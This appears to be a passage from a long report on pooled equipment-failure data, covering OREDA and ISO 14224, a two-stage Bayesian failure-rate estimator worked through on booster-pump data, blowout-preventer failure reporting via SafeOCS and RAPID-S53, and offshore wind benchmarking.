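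The database can publish its method and stay closed because the standard describes only the form of the records. It contains no failure records or recommended failure rates, so a rival that buys its 272 pages of definitions for 227 Swiss francs still has to collect its own data.

In return, companies outside OREDA start keeping records that OREDA could use. A company that has set up its maintenance system to follow ISO 14224 can join without translating years of repair logs, and equipment makers and contractors learn the same terms. China National Petroleum Corporation, which is on none of OREDA's membership lists from 2017 to 2026, proposed the Chinese version of the standard. (That version came into force in September 2006, three months before ISO replaced the edition it was based on.)

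OREDA also shapes the ISO standard. Many of the national delegates in its working group have been OREDA representatives, so problems they meet while collecting data can lead to changes in the next edition. This gives a handful of oil companies a good deal of influence over a standard the whole industry uses.

### What goes wrong

Collecting data for phase XII took Total a lot of work because the format requires many details for each item and an analysis of every failure, however minor. A company has good reason to investigate a compressor that stopped, but much less reason to investigate a slight leak that a technician fixed in ten minutes.

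According to Selvik's list, the standard requires only five fields in a failure record: the record number, the equipment's identity, the date, the failure mode and the effect on the unit's function. The mechanism, the cause and the part that failed are optional. Even the compulsory fields need some analysis, since somebody has to decide how much a small fault affected the machine.

In *Reliability improvement of compressors based on asset fleet reliability data*, Schulze Spüntrup, Londoño and colleagues studied OREDA's records for 22 offshore compressors on eight installations. "Unknown" was the most common entry for the part that failed. Leaks of the gas being compressed, which are among the most dangerous failures a gas compressor can have, made up 6.25% of all failures. In nearly a third of these leaks (2% of all failures), the part that leaked was recorded as unknown.

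Schulze Spüntrup and colleagues also found combinations they considered illogical, such as an abnormal instrument reading from an unknown part. They argued that anyone who sees a wrong reading must know which instrument it came from. That seems too strict, because a technician can know which gauge is wrong without knowing whether the sensor, the wiring or the control card is faulty. They also gave a broader and more convincing explanation, that different people in different companies write the records and classify similar events differently.

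Better records can also make a company's equipment look less reliable. The first edition of ISO 14224 warns about this for fire and gas detectors. If one company logs every detector head it replaces and another treats the same replacements as routine and logs none, the first will appear to have less reliable detectors. The standard therefore has an extra field for how long the company logged each type of repair. If a company followed a detector for 10,000 hours but logged replacements for only 5,000 of them, an analyst can divide the number of replacements by 5,000 instead of 10,000, which doubles the estimated rate.

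Selvik and Ford describe a related problem with subsea data. Collecting it is slow and expensive, so collectors often concentrate on failures and sometimes do not record other maintenance during which the equipment was out of service. This makes the recorded hours in service too high and the failure rate too low.

Repair times are harder still. Engineers often summarise them as MTTR, usually short for "mean time to repair". Some count only the repair work, others add the wait for parts and people, and others also include the time before anyone noticed the failure. Compressor A's repair time could be three hours or fifty, depending on whether the wait is counted. The crew noticed A's failure at once, but a safety valve stuck open may go unnoticed until its next test.

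Selvik and Ford calculated how much the choice of definition matters in two illustrations, with altered failure data and assumed repair times:

- For the control modules, where someone notices a failure within hours, the narrowest definition gives about an hour and a half out of action per year and the broadest about seven and a half hours.
- For safety valves inside wells, with a test every six months, the narrowest definition gives about 16 minutes per year and the broadest about two days.

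The third edition of ISO 14224 introduces separate terms for the different meanings, but Selvik and Ford expect engineers to keep using the old abbreviation.

Even with agreed terms, the recorded times are often guesses. A repair vessel may do several jobs on one trip, and collectors have no fixed way to divide its travelling time among the jobs. Reports on replacing a choke, a valve that regulates a well's flow, too often give a round figure such as 24 hours. Many collectors copy the data from another system long after the event. If the original report omitted something, and the people who did the work have left or forgotten the details, the information can't be recovered.

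Maintenance staff do much of this recording, but the benefits go mostly to analysts and designers elsewhere. In talks in 2014 and 2016, Selvik said the benefits had to become more visible to operating and maintenance staff.

Some staff have a reason not to record a failure. Selvik and Ford give the example of a valve that is allowed to leak by up to 2.0 bar during a test but leaks by 2.1. A failed test means more paperwork and more frequent tests, so the crew may extend the test or adjust something until the valve passes. The failure then never reaches the database, which makes the valve look more reliable than it is.

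Selvik and Isaksen recommended setting up maintenance systems so that collecting reliability data takes less effort. But they expected that cost cutting in the oil industry would probably reduce the amount and quality of the data.

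## OREDA: from shared records to a failure rate

The method behind OREDA's handbook estimates both the average failure rate for a type of machine and how much that rate varies between sites, because machines of the same type fail at different underlying rates at different sites. If they all failed at the same underlying rate, the simplest calculation would be enough: add up every member's failures and divide by their total hours.

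### Why one rate is not enough

Cunha (2025), in *A Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Failure Count Data*, a doctoral thesis from the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, sets out this method and gives OREDA data on which to try it. The data cover 25 booster pumps, which raise the pressure in a pipeline when the natural pressure is too low to keep the fluid moving. The pumps stand on five installations, called sites here. Adding up the pumps at each site gives these rates:

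| Site | Pumps | Failures | Hours | Failures per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 51,649 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 6 | 37 | 71,898 | 5.15 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 140,537 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 70,406 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 | 65,803 | 1.67 |
| All | 25 | 82 | 400,293 | 2.05 |

If every pump had failed at the overall rate of 2.05, site 2 would have had about 15 failures. It had 37, far more than chance would explain. All six pumps at site 2 failed at least five times, so the excess didn't come from one bad pump. Only one of the other 19 pumps failed that often.

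Cunha points out that the equipment in OREDA comes from different suppliers, works under different conditions and is maintained differently. Site 2 may have poor pumps, harsh operating conditions or a crew that records more of its faults, and the counts alone don't show which.

For somebody about to install a booster pump, 2.05 is therefore a poor summary. The new pump might be like those at site 3 or like those at site 2, whose rate is nearly five times as high. A useful estimate has to show that range.

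### The estimator, step by step

The method treats pumps at the same site as alike, because they share the same conditions, but lets the sites differ. In the formulas below, n is the number of sites, site i had kᵢ failures in tᵢ hours, and T is the total hours across all sites.

1. Calculate the pooled rate, r = Σkᵢ / T. For the booster pumps this is 82 / 400,293, or 2.05 per 10,000 hours.
2. Measure how far the sites stray from the pooled rate, V = Σ (kᵢ − r·tᵢ)² / tᵢ. Each term compares a site's failures with the number it would have had at the pooled rate.
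3. Subtract what chance alone would produce and rescale the rest to get the between-site variance, s² = (V − (n − 1)·r) × T / (T² − Σtᵢ²).
4. Calculate a new mean, m, in which each site's own rate has the weight 1 / (r/tᵢ + s²).
5. Fit a gamma distribution with the mean m and the variance s². Its two parameters are a = m²/s² and b = m/s².

Step 3 is the least obvious. Even if all five sites had the same underlying rate, their counts would differ by chance, and V would average (n − 1)·r, which is 0.00082 here. The actual V is 0.00867, more than ten times as large, so nearly all the variation between the sites reflects real differences in their rates. The standard deviation, s, is 1.60 per 10,000 hours.

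The weights in step 4 depend on r/tᵢ, the uncertainty in a site's rate due to its limited hours, and s², the real spread between sites. When the spread is small, sites with more hours get more weight, much as in the pooled rate. Here the spread is large and a long record at one site is little evidence about the others, so the weights are nearly equal. Site 3, which has the lowest failure rate, has 35% of the hours but gets only 21% of the weight, so the mean rises from 2.05 to 2.20.

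The gamma distribution in step 5 is a common choice for an unknown rate because it allows only positive values and can have a long tail of high ones. For the booster pumps, a is 1.90 and b is 8,645 hours. By this estimate, about nine in ten sites have rates between 0.4 and 5.3 failures per 10,000 hours.

None of this requires more than a spreadsheet, which according to Cunha is why OREDA uses it. Sometimes, though, the subtraction in step 3 gives zero or a negative number, which can't be a variance. The handbook's fallback is to use the ordinary sample variance of the site rates instead. (ISO 14224 describes the same procedure with a different rule for this case.)

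### Adding one pump's own record

The fitted distribution can now serve as the prior for a particular pump, with a treated as a number of failures and b as a number of hours. Adding the pump's own record to this prior is called the gamma-Poisson update. The name comes from the gamma prior and the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of failures when they occur at random at a constant rate.

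Cunha's example is a pump at an oil and gas company that failed 21 times in 35,981 hours, or 5.84 times per 10,000 hours:

(1.90 + 21) / (8,645 + 35,981) ≈ 5.13 per 10,000 hours

Cunha reports the same figure for the constant-rate model, 0.00051325 per hour. The 90% interval around it runs from about 3.5 to 7.0.

The pool of 400,293 hours gets a weight of only 8,645 hours because failure rates vary so much between sites. The pooled data can show what range of rates is plausible, but not where in that range a new pump will fall. The pump's own record therefore gets about 80% of the weight, which moves the estimate most of the way to the pump's own rate.

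If the analyst had ignored the differences and counted all 82 failures and 400,293 hours as experience with this pump, the estimate would have been 2.36, although the pump had failed at two and a half times that rate for four years.

### When the worst site stays out

OREDA's reciprocity rule can't prevent a company from withholding its worst data. To show the effect, the table below repeats the calculation without site 2 and then, for comparison, without site 3, which has the lowest rate. All rates are per 10,000 hours.

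| | All five sites | Without site 2 | Without site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 2.05 | 1.37 | 2.58 |
| Standard deviation between sites | 1.60 | 0.31 | 1.73 |
| Mean of the prior | 2.20 | 1.41 | 2.51 |
| Weight of the prior, in hours | 8,645 | about 151,600 | 8,355 |
| Updated estimate for the pump | 5.13 | 2.26 | 5.21 |

Leaving out the best site hardly changes the pump's estimated failure rate, but leaving out the worst one cuts it by more than half, even though the pump's own record is the same.

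The main reason is that the other four sites have similar rates; the lower mean explains only a small part. The sites' counts differ less than chance alone would normally produce if the underlying rates were identical, so the between-site variance from step 3 is negative and the fallback rule gives a standard deviation of only 0.31. Because the sites seem so similar, the prior now counts as about 17 years of continuous running, about four times the pump's own four years.

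The estimate is thus too low, and its 90% interval, from about 1.7 to 2.9, is too narrow. That interval doesn't overlap with the one from all five sites. A reader couldn't tell from the four remaining records that a fifth is missing, since the four agree more closely than all five do.

The pump's owner could still notice the problem, because the prior from four sites predicts about 5 failures in the pump's 35,981 hours and the pump had 21. A careful analyst would conclude that the pump isn't like the others and set the prior aside. But generic data matter most to a company that has no record of its own to compare, such as one designing a new platform. Using only the four sites, that company would plan for a rate of 1.41 and believe that anything above 2 was unlikely, whereas with all five it would plan for 2.20 and know that a rate of 5 was possible.

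Adding a safety margin would not help much. *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* (Vatn, 2024) describes how to set the time between tests of safety equipment, starting from a prior based on OREDA or a similar source. It follows IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, in using a cautious estimate that has a 70% chance of being above the true rate. Vatn's formula raises the booster pump's estimate from 5.13 to 5.45 with all five sites, and from 2.26 to about 2.4 without site 2. The margin is small because it depends on the prior's uncertainty, which is understated here.

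The risk from hidden faults in a safety device grows with both the failure rate and the time between tests. An operator who mistakenly assumed a failure rate of 2.26 instead of 5.13 could therefore more than double the time between tests and still appear to meet the same target.

A company can cause this without hiding anything. A site like site 2 may be missing from the pool only because its records are poor, as may have been the case for some of Total's sites in phase XII.

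### A rate that changes with time

The method assumes that each machine fails at a constant rate throughout its life, but Cunha's pump failed 16 times in the first half of its 35,981 hours and 5 times in the second. If the rate were constant, a split this uneven in that direction would happen less than 1% of the time. The estimate of 5.13 failures per 10,000 hours is too low for the first half, when the rate was about 9, and too high for the second, when it was about 3. A maintenance planner cares most about the next few years, so using the constant rate would probably lead to too much maintenance.

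Other equipment gets worse with age. Offshore machines face corrosion, vibration and high pressure, and repairs at sea often fix only the part that failed.

Cunha replaces the constant rate with one that follows a Weibull distribution:

rate at time t = (β/α) × (t/α)^(β − 1)

The failure rate falls over time if the shape, β, is below 1, stays constant if β is exactly 1, and rises if β is above 1. The scale, α, is the age by which a machine will on average have failed once. Cunha assumes "minimal repair", in which a repaired machine is as worn as it was just before it failed.

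The new model needs separate priors for α and β, so the pool has to supply four parameters instead of two. No simple update formula exists, so a search program looks for the best-fitting priors and a simulation does the updating. Because the search can give a different prior each time, Cunha, Azevedo and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Population Variability-based Methodology for Reliability Assessment*, ran an earlier version 30 times on invented data. They left the variability between runs for future work.

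Tests on invented data, where the right answer is known, show how much data the model needs. Cunha generated five failure times with a scale of 3,567 hours. With a prior from five invented sites of five machines each, the average estimate of the scale was 8,373 hours, more than twice the true value. A prior from 50 sites of 50 machines each lowered the average only to 6,591 hours. The estimates of the shape were closer, at 1.58 and 1.38 against a true value of 1.34. Cunha considers the method robust, but a company with five sites and a few failures couldn't rely on its estimate of the scale.

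For the real pump, Cunha reports that the Weibull rate is consistently lower than the constant one, and concludes that using the constant rate could cause unnecessary maintenance. That is plausible for the later years, but the Weibull curve looks too low. A rate below 5.13 throughout the record implies fewer than 18.5 failures, and the pump had 21. The printed updating formula may be part of the cause. It treats each failure time as the lifetime of a separate machine, but the model assumes a single machine that was patched up after each failure and kept running.

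Better data would help more than a better formula. Cunha's table gives only the number of failures and the hours for each pump, so it can't show whether the pumps in the pool improved or wore out. OREDA's members could check this using the dates in its failure records. Petrobras, an OREDA member and the intended user of the work, supported it, and Cunha built both models into a program called Petrobayes.

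### Few sites

In the booster-pump example, the between-site variance is estimated from five numbers, and removing one of them reduced the standard deviation by four-fifths. Yet the update treats the fitted prior as if it were known exactly. A fully Bayesian (or hierarchical) method would also put a probability distribution on the prior's own parameters, but it would take more computing and the analyst would have to justify more choices.

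Bunea, Cooke and colleagues (2003), in *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution*, criticise a method closely related to OREDA's that the Finnish analyst Jussi Vaurio proposed in 1987. Vaurio's method also fits a gamma prior to the mean and variance of the site rates. Neither his method nor the steps above work if no site has had a failure, because the mean and variance are then both zero. This is a problem for safety equipment, which can go for years without failing.

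Bunea and colleagues also found that Vaurio's method can be too optimistic about a plant with a good record. In one test, five plants each had 5 failures in 10,000 hours and a sixth had none. Vaurio's method gave the sixth a rate of 0.58 per 10,000 hours, while their own model gave 1.30. The test had no true rate to compare these estimates with, so it shows only that the choice of method can more than double the estimated rate.

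Part of the optimism may come from using the same data twice. A company in the pool contributes its records to the prior and then uses them again in the update. It could leave its own site out when fitting the prior, but with so few sites this can make the estimate worse. The owner of site 2 would then start from an overconfident prior fitted to the other four sites and estimate a rate of 2.61 for pumps that had actually failed at a rate of 5.15.

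With more sites, pooling improves estimates on average. Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tested nine ways of estimating failure rates on records from American nuclear plants. They used records from 1998 to 2000 to estimate each plant's failure rates for five types of component, then compared the estimates with the same plant's records from 2001 to 2015.

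The best methods sometimes had about half the error of estimates based only on each plant's own record. One of the best gave every plant the industry average, which surprised Gribok and colleagues because the plants clearly differed. Three years of data on a component that rarely fails probably give too little information about one plant to beat even a crude average. OREDA's estimator belongs to the method-of-moments family, which was not among the best three.

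Pooling also didn't improve every estimate. Gribok and colleagues compared 218 pairs of plant and component, across five types of component, and their preferred pooling method did worse than the plant's own record in 75 of them. Pooling could do especially badly for a plant with an unusually high failure rate, because it pulls that plant's estimate towards the average. A regulator or an industry body may find this acceptable because error is lower across the plants as a whole, but the plants that pooling serves worst may be the ones that most need an accurate estimate of their risk.

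### Old records and mixed failures

Most of the records behind a published rate can be old, and in the 2009 handbook this was true of more than the compressors. Only 98 of the 714 units in its seven classes of machinery and electrical equipment were new. Pumps had a higher share of new units than most classes, with 52 out of 212, while none of the 88 gas turbines were new.

Vatn's procedure gives older data less weight. At each update, the analyst multiplies the previous failures and hours by 0.9 before adding the new ones. This leaves the old failure rate unchanged but reduces its influence on the new one. If updates happen every three years, a record loses half its weight in about 20 years. The factor of 0.9 is a judgement, and Vatn suggests it for equipment that wears out or that engineers have since improved.

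The rate also depends on which failures the analyst counts. Cunha's figures for the booster pumps combine critical and degraded failures, so the rate of 5.13 measures how often a pump needs attention. The rate at which it stops must be lower, but the table doesn't separate the two kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how much lower. Wind power has a similar problem. Anderson (2023) notes in *On the sensitivity of wind turbine failure rate estimates to failure definitions* that published rates are hard to compare.

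A company can introduce its own error by mixing definitions. If it counted only the critical failures of its own pump but combined them with a prior based on both kinds of failure, the result would be neither a rate of critical failures nor a rate of both kinds together.

### What the data have saved

Better failure rates can save money by showing that a cheaper design is reliable enough, or that an expensive repair at sea is likely enough to justify a spare. Cunha repeats a figure of 70 million US dollars for the total that two oil companies saved by choosing alternative designs, with reliability data playing a key role.

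The evidence for this figure is thin. Cunha credits it to *Challenges in the reliability and maintainability data collection for offshore wind turbines* (Hameed, Vatn and Heggset, 2011), which proposes a data collection scheme for wind farms and is at best a second-hand source for what two oil companies saved. OREDA's timeline lists a cost-benefit study for 1993 but gives no result. The abstract of the 1996 account by Sandtorv and colleagues doesn't mention a saving either.

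Cunha reports the claim without naming the companies or the designs, or saying how much of the saving the companies would have made without the data. The figure could well be true, since a single change to an offshore design can be worth millions. But we can't use it to work out what OREDA is worth to its members or to predict a similar return from a new database in another industry.

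## Blowout preventers: an industry database beside a government one

OREDA's members share failure records voluntarily, but American law has required offshore operators to report failures of one kind of equipment, the blowout preventer, since July 2016. The government keeps a database of these failures, and the drilling industry started its own private one at about the same time.

A blowout preventer (BOP) is a stack of large valves on top of an oil or gas well. If oil or gas starts to force its way up, the crew can close the valves around the drill pipe, or cut the pipe with steel blades and seal the hole. The weight of the fluid in the well normally holds the pressure back, and on many wells the crew never closes the preventer except to test it. Like Rausand's gate valve, it could be broken for some time without anybody noticing, so crews open and close most of its valves every 7 days.

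### How reporting became law

Analysts used to collect data on blowout preventer failures in occasional studies. *Reliability of Deepwater Subsea BOP, Phase II DW*, for example, covers wells that 26 rigs drilled in 1997 and 1998 and draws mainly on daily drilling reports. In April 2010, the blowout preventer under the Deepwater Horizon rig failed to seal a well in the Gulf of Mexico. The disaster killed 11 workers and spilled 134 million gallons of oil, according to ENR's *Biden Administration Restores Offshore Drilling Safety Rule*.

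In November 2012 the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association that also writes technical standards, published *Blowout Prevention Equipment Systems for Drilling Wells*, usually known as API Standard 53. It covers the installation and testing of blowout preventers and includes a procedure for reporting failures. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates drilling in federal waters, made that procedure compulsory in its well control rule, published in April 2016.

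BSEE has since changed several times who should receive the reports. The other possible recipient is SafeOCS, a confidential reporting programme that the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) runs for BSEE. OCS stands for Outer Continental Shelf, the sea bed under federal control.

| Rule | Where operators send failure reports |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | BSEE or, from October 2016, SafeOCS |
| May 2019 | SafeOCS |
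| August 2023 | Both SafeOCS and BSEE |
| Proposed, February 2026 | SafeOCS |

The 2016 announcement in Informed Infrastructure's *SafeOCS Program Expanded to Accept Equipment Failure Data* presented SafeOCS as an option for reporting failures. BSEE's revised *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) required companies to send failure data there. BSEE (2022) then proposed to drop the outside recipient, but the final rule of 2023 kept both recipients. The latest proposal is in BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), which follows an order from President Trump to remove burdens on energy companies.

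That proposal had not changed the regulations by 11 August 2026, the date of the text in eCFR's *What are the general requirements for BOP systems and system components?*. Under that text, a failure is any condition that prevents the equipment from meeting its functional specification, so a leak on deck counts even if nobody was relying on the part. The operator must notify BSEE, SafeOCS and the manufacturer within 30 days. It must start an investigation within 90 days of the failure and finish it within another 120. It must also report any resulting change to the manufacturer's design or its own procedures.

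### The industry's database

The private database is RAPID-S53, the Reliability and Performance Information Database for equipment covered by API Standard 53. The International Association of Drilling Contractors and the International Association of Oil and Gas Producers run it as a joint industry project. The project combined two groups that had been collecting blowout preventer data separately, according to Drilling Contractor's *Joint Industry Project formed to establish BOP Reliability Database*. World Oil (2019) dates the project to 2015, before the government's rule.

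By August 2019 the database held more than 7,900 event reports. Drilling Contractor's *Rapid-S53 advances well control equipment design, manufacturing, operation and maintenance* (2019) lists 13 drilling contractors, 12 operators and three equipment manufacturers as taking part. SafeOCS has fewer than half as many reports for the whole of 2017 to 2019, probably because it covers only American waters while RAPID-S53 is meant for drilling worldwide. Mike Kucharski, the project's manager, told an ISO seminar that its developers had benchmarked the database against ISO 14224. (Kucharski (2022), in *Well Control System Performance Improvement through Data Sharing*, gives both the benchmark and the worldwide mission.)

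The industry hoped at first that one report would be enough for both databases. Ainsworth reported in *In phase 2, BOP reliability database JIP to invite additional members* (2016) that the project was discussing with BSEE whether its database could satisfy the new rule. BSEE instead named BTS as the recipient, so a company that files a failure in RAPID-S53 must still report it to SafeOCS. BTS lists the industry project as a collaborator and receives "input" from it, but does not specify which records that includes. BTS wrote in its report for 2023 that it was also working with the industry to automate some data transfer, to save operators work.

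BTS gives the industry the same published reports and monthly updated online charts that everyone else gets. A failure can be in both databases, so adding their totals would count some failures twice.

### What the confidentiality law forbids

SafeOCS operates under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and renewed in 2018. It covers data that a federal agency collects under a promise to use them only for statistics. Without the respondent's consent, the agency may not release the data in a form that identifies the respondent, or let anyone use them to regulate or prosecute the respondent.

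SafeOCS assures operators on its website that identifiable data are protected from release to the public, BSEE and other government agencies, and from Freedom of Information Act requests. BSEE therefore can't fine a company based on a SafeOCS report, even though a BSEE rule requires the company to submit it.

But the protection covers only data that operators submit directly to SafeOCS. Since the 2023 rule, BSEE has been entitled to its own copy of each notice, and CIPSEA doesn't apply to that copy. BSEE can use it for enforcement, and the public can request it, although legal exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, may keep parts of it private.

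### What the reports show

As of August 2026, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023) is the latest annual report on this equipment in the bureau's list of recent publications. It measures exposure in "BOP days". A rig with one blowout preventer (BOP) adds one BOP day for each day it works, while a rig with two adds 1.69 because it has about 1.69 times as many parts that could fail.

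| Year | Active operators | Operators that reported | BOP days | Failures found in maintenance or testing | Failures in operation | Failures per 1,000 BOP days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22 | 9 | 16,365 | 262 | 75 | 20.6 |
| 2022 | 24 | 14 | 15,908 | 448 | 72 | 32.7 |
| 2021 | 21 | 12 | 13,264 | 348 | 70 | 31.5 |
| 2020 | 27 | 14 | 14,068 | 594 | 70 | 47.2 |
| 2019 | 29 | 13 | 18,305 | 871 | 124 | 54.4 |
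| 2018 | 30 | 14 | 18,389 | 1,055 | 142 | 65.1 |
| 2017 | 28 | 18 | 17,467 | 1,231 | 200 | 81.9 |

The "maintenance or testing" column covers work before the preventer goes into service on a well. The "in operation" column covers everything after that, including the regular tests during drilling.

The table includes exposure, so it can be used to calculate failure rates for single parts. Operators reported 587 failures of pressure regulators on subsea systems over the seven years. A typical rig with two preventers has up to 48 regulators, or about 28 per BOP day. Over 77,568 subsea BOP days, that makes about 2.2 million regulator-days. The failure rate is therefore about one per regulator every ten years, or 11 per million hours. The true rate is probably higher, since some rigs have fewer regulators and operators don't report every failure.

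The pool has also helped expose faults that many rigs share, such as the loss of nickel from the coating on certain seal plates. Operators reported 4 cases in 2018, 45 in 2019, 97 in 2020, 24 in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 2 in 2023. Investigators traced all 192 to demineralised water in the fluid that operates the valves. BSEE published a safety alert in June 2022, but cases had already fallen by three quarters in 2021, so most operators must have learned of the problem earlier, perhaps from BTS's annual reports or from the manufacturers.

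A newer fault affected the telescopic joint, a sliding section of pipe that lets a drilling vessel rise and fall with the waves. Failures of the joint rose from one in 2022 to ten in 2023, and one failure spilled 48 barrels of fluid into the sea. The manufacturer has redesigned the joint.

The fall in the overall rate is harder to interpret. BTS interprets the 2023 figures as improved performance, and some of the improvement is certainly real. But nearly all of the decline since 2020 is in failures that crews found during maintenance or testing, which fell from 594 to 262. Failures in operation rose slightly, from 70 to 75. Adjusted for the days spent on each activity, the failure rate fell by about 60% in maintenance and testing and by about 13% in operation. The nickel problem can explain at most 95 of the 332 fewer failures in maintenance and testing.

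Better equipment should have reduced both rates, though not necessarily by the same amount. Another explanation is that operators now report fewer of the failures they find on deck. Unless the operator reports them, those failures appear only in its own files, while a failure during drilling may stop work and show up in other records.

The counts also change after publication. Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing* gave 1,129 failures for 2017, citing the first full-year report, but the 2023 edition gives 1,431 for that year. BTS revises old figures as late reports arrive and may also have changed what it counts. The 2023 total may rise too.

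### Finding the failures that nobody reported

BTS can check some of the reports against a second source. Operators must send BSEE a weekly report on each active well, and BSEE passes these on to BTS. Reviewers search them for "stack pulls", in which a failure forces the crew to take the whole preventer off the well for repair. A stack pull halts drilling, so an operator can hardly leave it out of the weekly report.

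The weekly reports from 2019 to 2023 include 51 stack pulls that operators had not reported to SafeOCS. Of these, 42 involved surface systems, where the preventer sits above the water, and 9 involved subsea systems. BTS's yearly figures add up to 84 surface stack pulls and 31 subsea ones, so operators had failed to report half of the surface pulls and 29% of the subsea pulls. (BTS gives higher percentages for the five years combined, but they don't match its own yearly counts.) In 2023, operators reported only three of nine surface stack pulls.

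These are among the most disruptive failures in the data, so operators probably don't report minor ones more fully. The subsea figures are more encouraging. Since 2020, SafeOCS has received more reports of subsea failures in operation than BTS has found in the weekly reports.

The check is limited because weekly reports usually contain too little detail to establish a cause, and BTS generally leaves out the smaller failures it finds in them. The weekly reports also come from the same companies, and a part that a contractor replaces onshore between jobs is unlikely to appear in either source. BTS notes that equipment owners often send surface preventers ashore for maintenance, and that operators may be less likely to report failures found there.

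The number of operators reporting no failures is another, weaker sign of underreporting. Only 4 of the 15 operators with surface systems reported a failure in 2023. The average operator had 257 surface BOP days that year, which at the reported rate would mean three or four failures. If failures occurred at random, such an operator would have about a one in forty chance of having none. Drilling is spread unevenly, so many of the 11 operators that reported none may have worked for only a few weeks. But if operators withhold failures, the true rate is higher than the reported one, and it is less likely that so many operators had none by chance.

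### A legal duty in place of reciprocity

SafeOCS can't use a reciprocity rule like OREDA's, because anyone can read its reports free of charge. It depends on the law instead.

The law has brought in far more companies. SafeOCS covers the Gulf of Mexico, which produces over 99% of the oil and gas from the American outer continental shelf. Between 2017 and 2023, 43 operators worked there, and the 23 that reported at least one failure accounted for 94% of the BOP days. A small operator that drills one well every few years would have little reason to join a group like OREDA, but it has the same duty to report as a major oil company.

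SafeOCS also runs a voluntary programme, which collects safety data such as near misses from companies that agree to share them (Collia and Moreau, 2019, *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data*). In 2024 SafeOCS was still using conferences to encourage more companies to take part, which suggests how much the duty to report matters.

The law has not produced much detail. Operators blamed "wear and tear" for 46% of subsea failures and 63% of surface ones, but BTS found that the information they sent didn't always support this. For 2023 it received investigation results for 14 of 55 surface failures, and only two of those investigations recommended a way to prevent a repeat. Some operators gave "continue testing and monitoring" as the lesson learned. OREDA's voluntary records have similar gaps, so the legal duty may not be to blame. Still, a company that reports only because it must has little reason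 to do more than fill in the form. BTS has tried to get better answers by revising the form.

OREDA's members can search individual records, but SafeOCS readers see only the tables and charts that BTS chooses to publish. BTS labels the operators in its charts with letters, though people in the industry could probably guess the largest from their share of the drilling.

Oil companies and environmental groups have mostly argued about who should receive the reports. When BSEE proposed in 2022 to collect them itself, the trade associations that signed API (2022) objected. ENR reported that environmental groups supported the final 2023 rule and oil interests opposed it. The Interior Department, BSEE's parent, said the rule repaired the 2019 version, which it said had weakened safety provisions. Under a new administration, BSEE now argues that the second copy is unnecessarily burdensome and that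 it can follow "equipment failure results and trends" without it.

The paperwork burden seems small. BSEE estimates that its 2026 proposal would save the industry $43,441 a year, or about $2,000 for each operator active in 2023, including savings on other paperwork. Operators probably care more about whether the regulator can read reports with their names on them.

The SafeOCS record gives only limited support to the usual argument for keeping the regulator out, which is that companies report more freely when nobody can use the reports against them. From 2019 to 2022, when reports mostly went to BTS alone, operators failed to report 42 of 99 stack pulls. They might have reported even fewer to BSEE, and the 2023 figures can't show the effect of the new rule because it came out in late August of that year.

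Confidentiality also makes the duty to report difficult to enforce. BTS can see which operators didn't report a stack pull, but giving BSEE their names would presumably reveal what is in their confidential files. BSEE could compare the weekly reports with its own copy of the failure notices and penalise companies that don't report, but it will lose that copy if the 2026 proposal takes effect.

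## Offshore wind, chemical plants and hydrogen equipment: later data pools

Operators of offshore wind farms, chemical plants and hydrogen stations have also tried to pool failure data, without a legal duty like the one for blowout preventers. The wind companies have shared figures every month since 2014. The chemical companies wrote stricter rules than OREDA's and seem to have collected few records under them. The hydrogen companies have several small collections, but their industry is so young that analysts often use failure rates from oil and gas instead.

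### Offshore wind: benchmarks instead of records

In 2011 Hameed, Vatn and Heggset proposed a data collection scheme for offshore wind modelled on OREDA. British wind farm owners soon set up a simpler joint industry project called SPARTA (System Performance, Availability and Reliability Trend Analysis). Its sponsors are The Crown Estate, which leases much of the British sea bed to wind farms, and ORE Catapult, a British research centre for offshore renewable energy. SPARTA's *2017/18 Portfolio Review* (2018) dates the project to 2013, while ORE Catapult's *SPARTA* gives 2015. The earlier date fits better because the data begin in January 2014.

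Unlike OREDA's members, who share records of individual failures, SPARTA's members share only monthly figures for their wind farms. According to *Performance & Reliability Report 2025* (Yardley, Isaacs and Suryawanshi, 2026), an owner can submit up to 159 figures on availability, production, reliability and operations, and then gets access to over 500 benchmarks. Each benchmark is a statistic for the whole group of farms, so an owner can see how its own farm compares without seeing any other owner's figures.

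One benchmark is production-based availability, which compares a turbine's output with what it should produce in the wind it had. A turbine that makes 700 kilowatts when it should make 1,000 scores 70%. In the six years to March 2025, the median farm scored 95.2% in a month, and a quarter of monthly scores were below 91.1%. An owner whose farm scored 90% would know that most farms do better and could look for the reason.

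The members use a published handbook of definitions and a common list of turbine components that a group of turbine owners and manufacturers agreed on. The list does for turbines roughly what ISO 14224 does for offshore equipment.

### How often a turbine needs a major repair

SPARTA also publishes some results. Yardley and colleagues report 0.09 major repairs per turbine per year, defining a major repair as one that needs a jack-up vessel, a ship that stands on legs on the seabed. The yearly figures from 2022 to 2025 ranged from 0.06 to 0.10.

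The pool covers 31 farms with 1,947 turbines, which would need about 175 major repairs a year at that rate. An average farm has 63 turbines and would need five or six a year, divided among blades, gearboxes, generators and other parts, so its operator could wait years to learn much about gearboxes from that farm's repairs alone.

Jack-up vessels are expensive, so owners do several repairs in one campaign, and some postponed repairs to replace more parts at once. The average campaign covered 5.4 components. This grouping makes the benchmark harder to use. Suppose a farm with 60 turbines had 12 major repairs in a year, when the benchmark predicts 5.4. If the repairs were independent, a count that high would occur by chance in only about one year in a hundred. But if the farm normally has one campaign a year, the 12 repairs could be two campaigns, which would happen in about one year in four.

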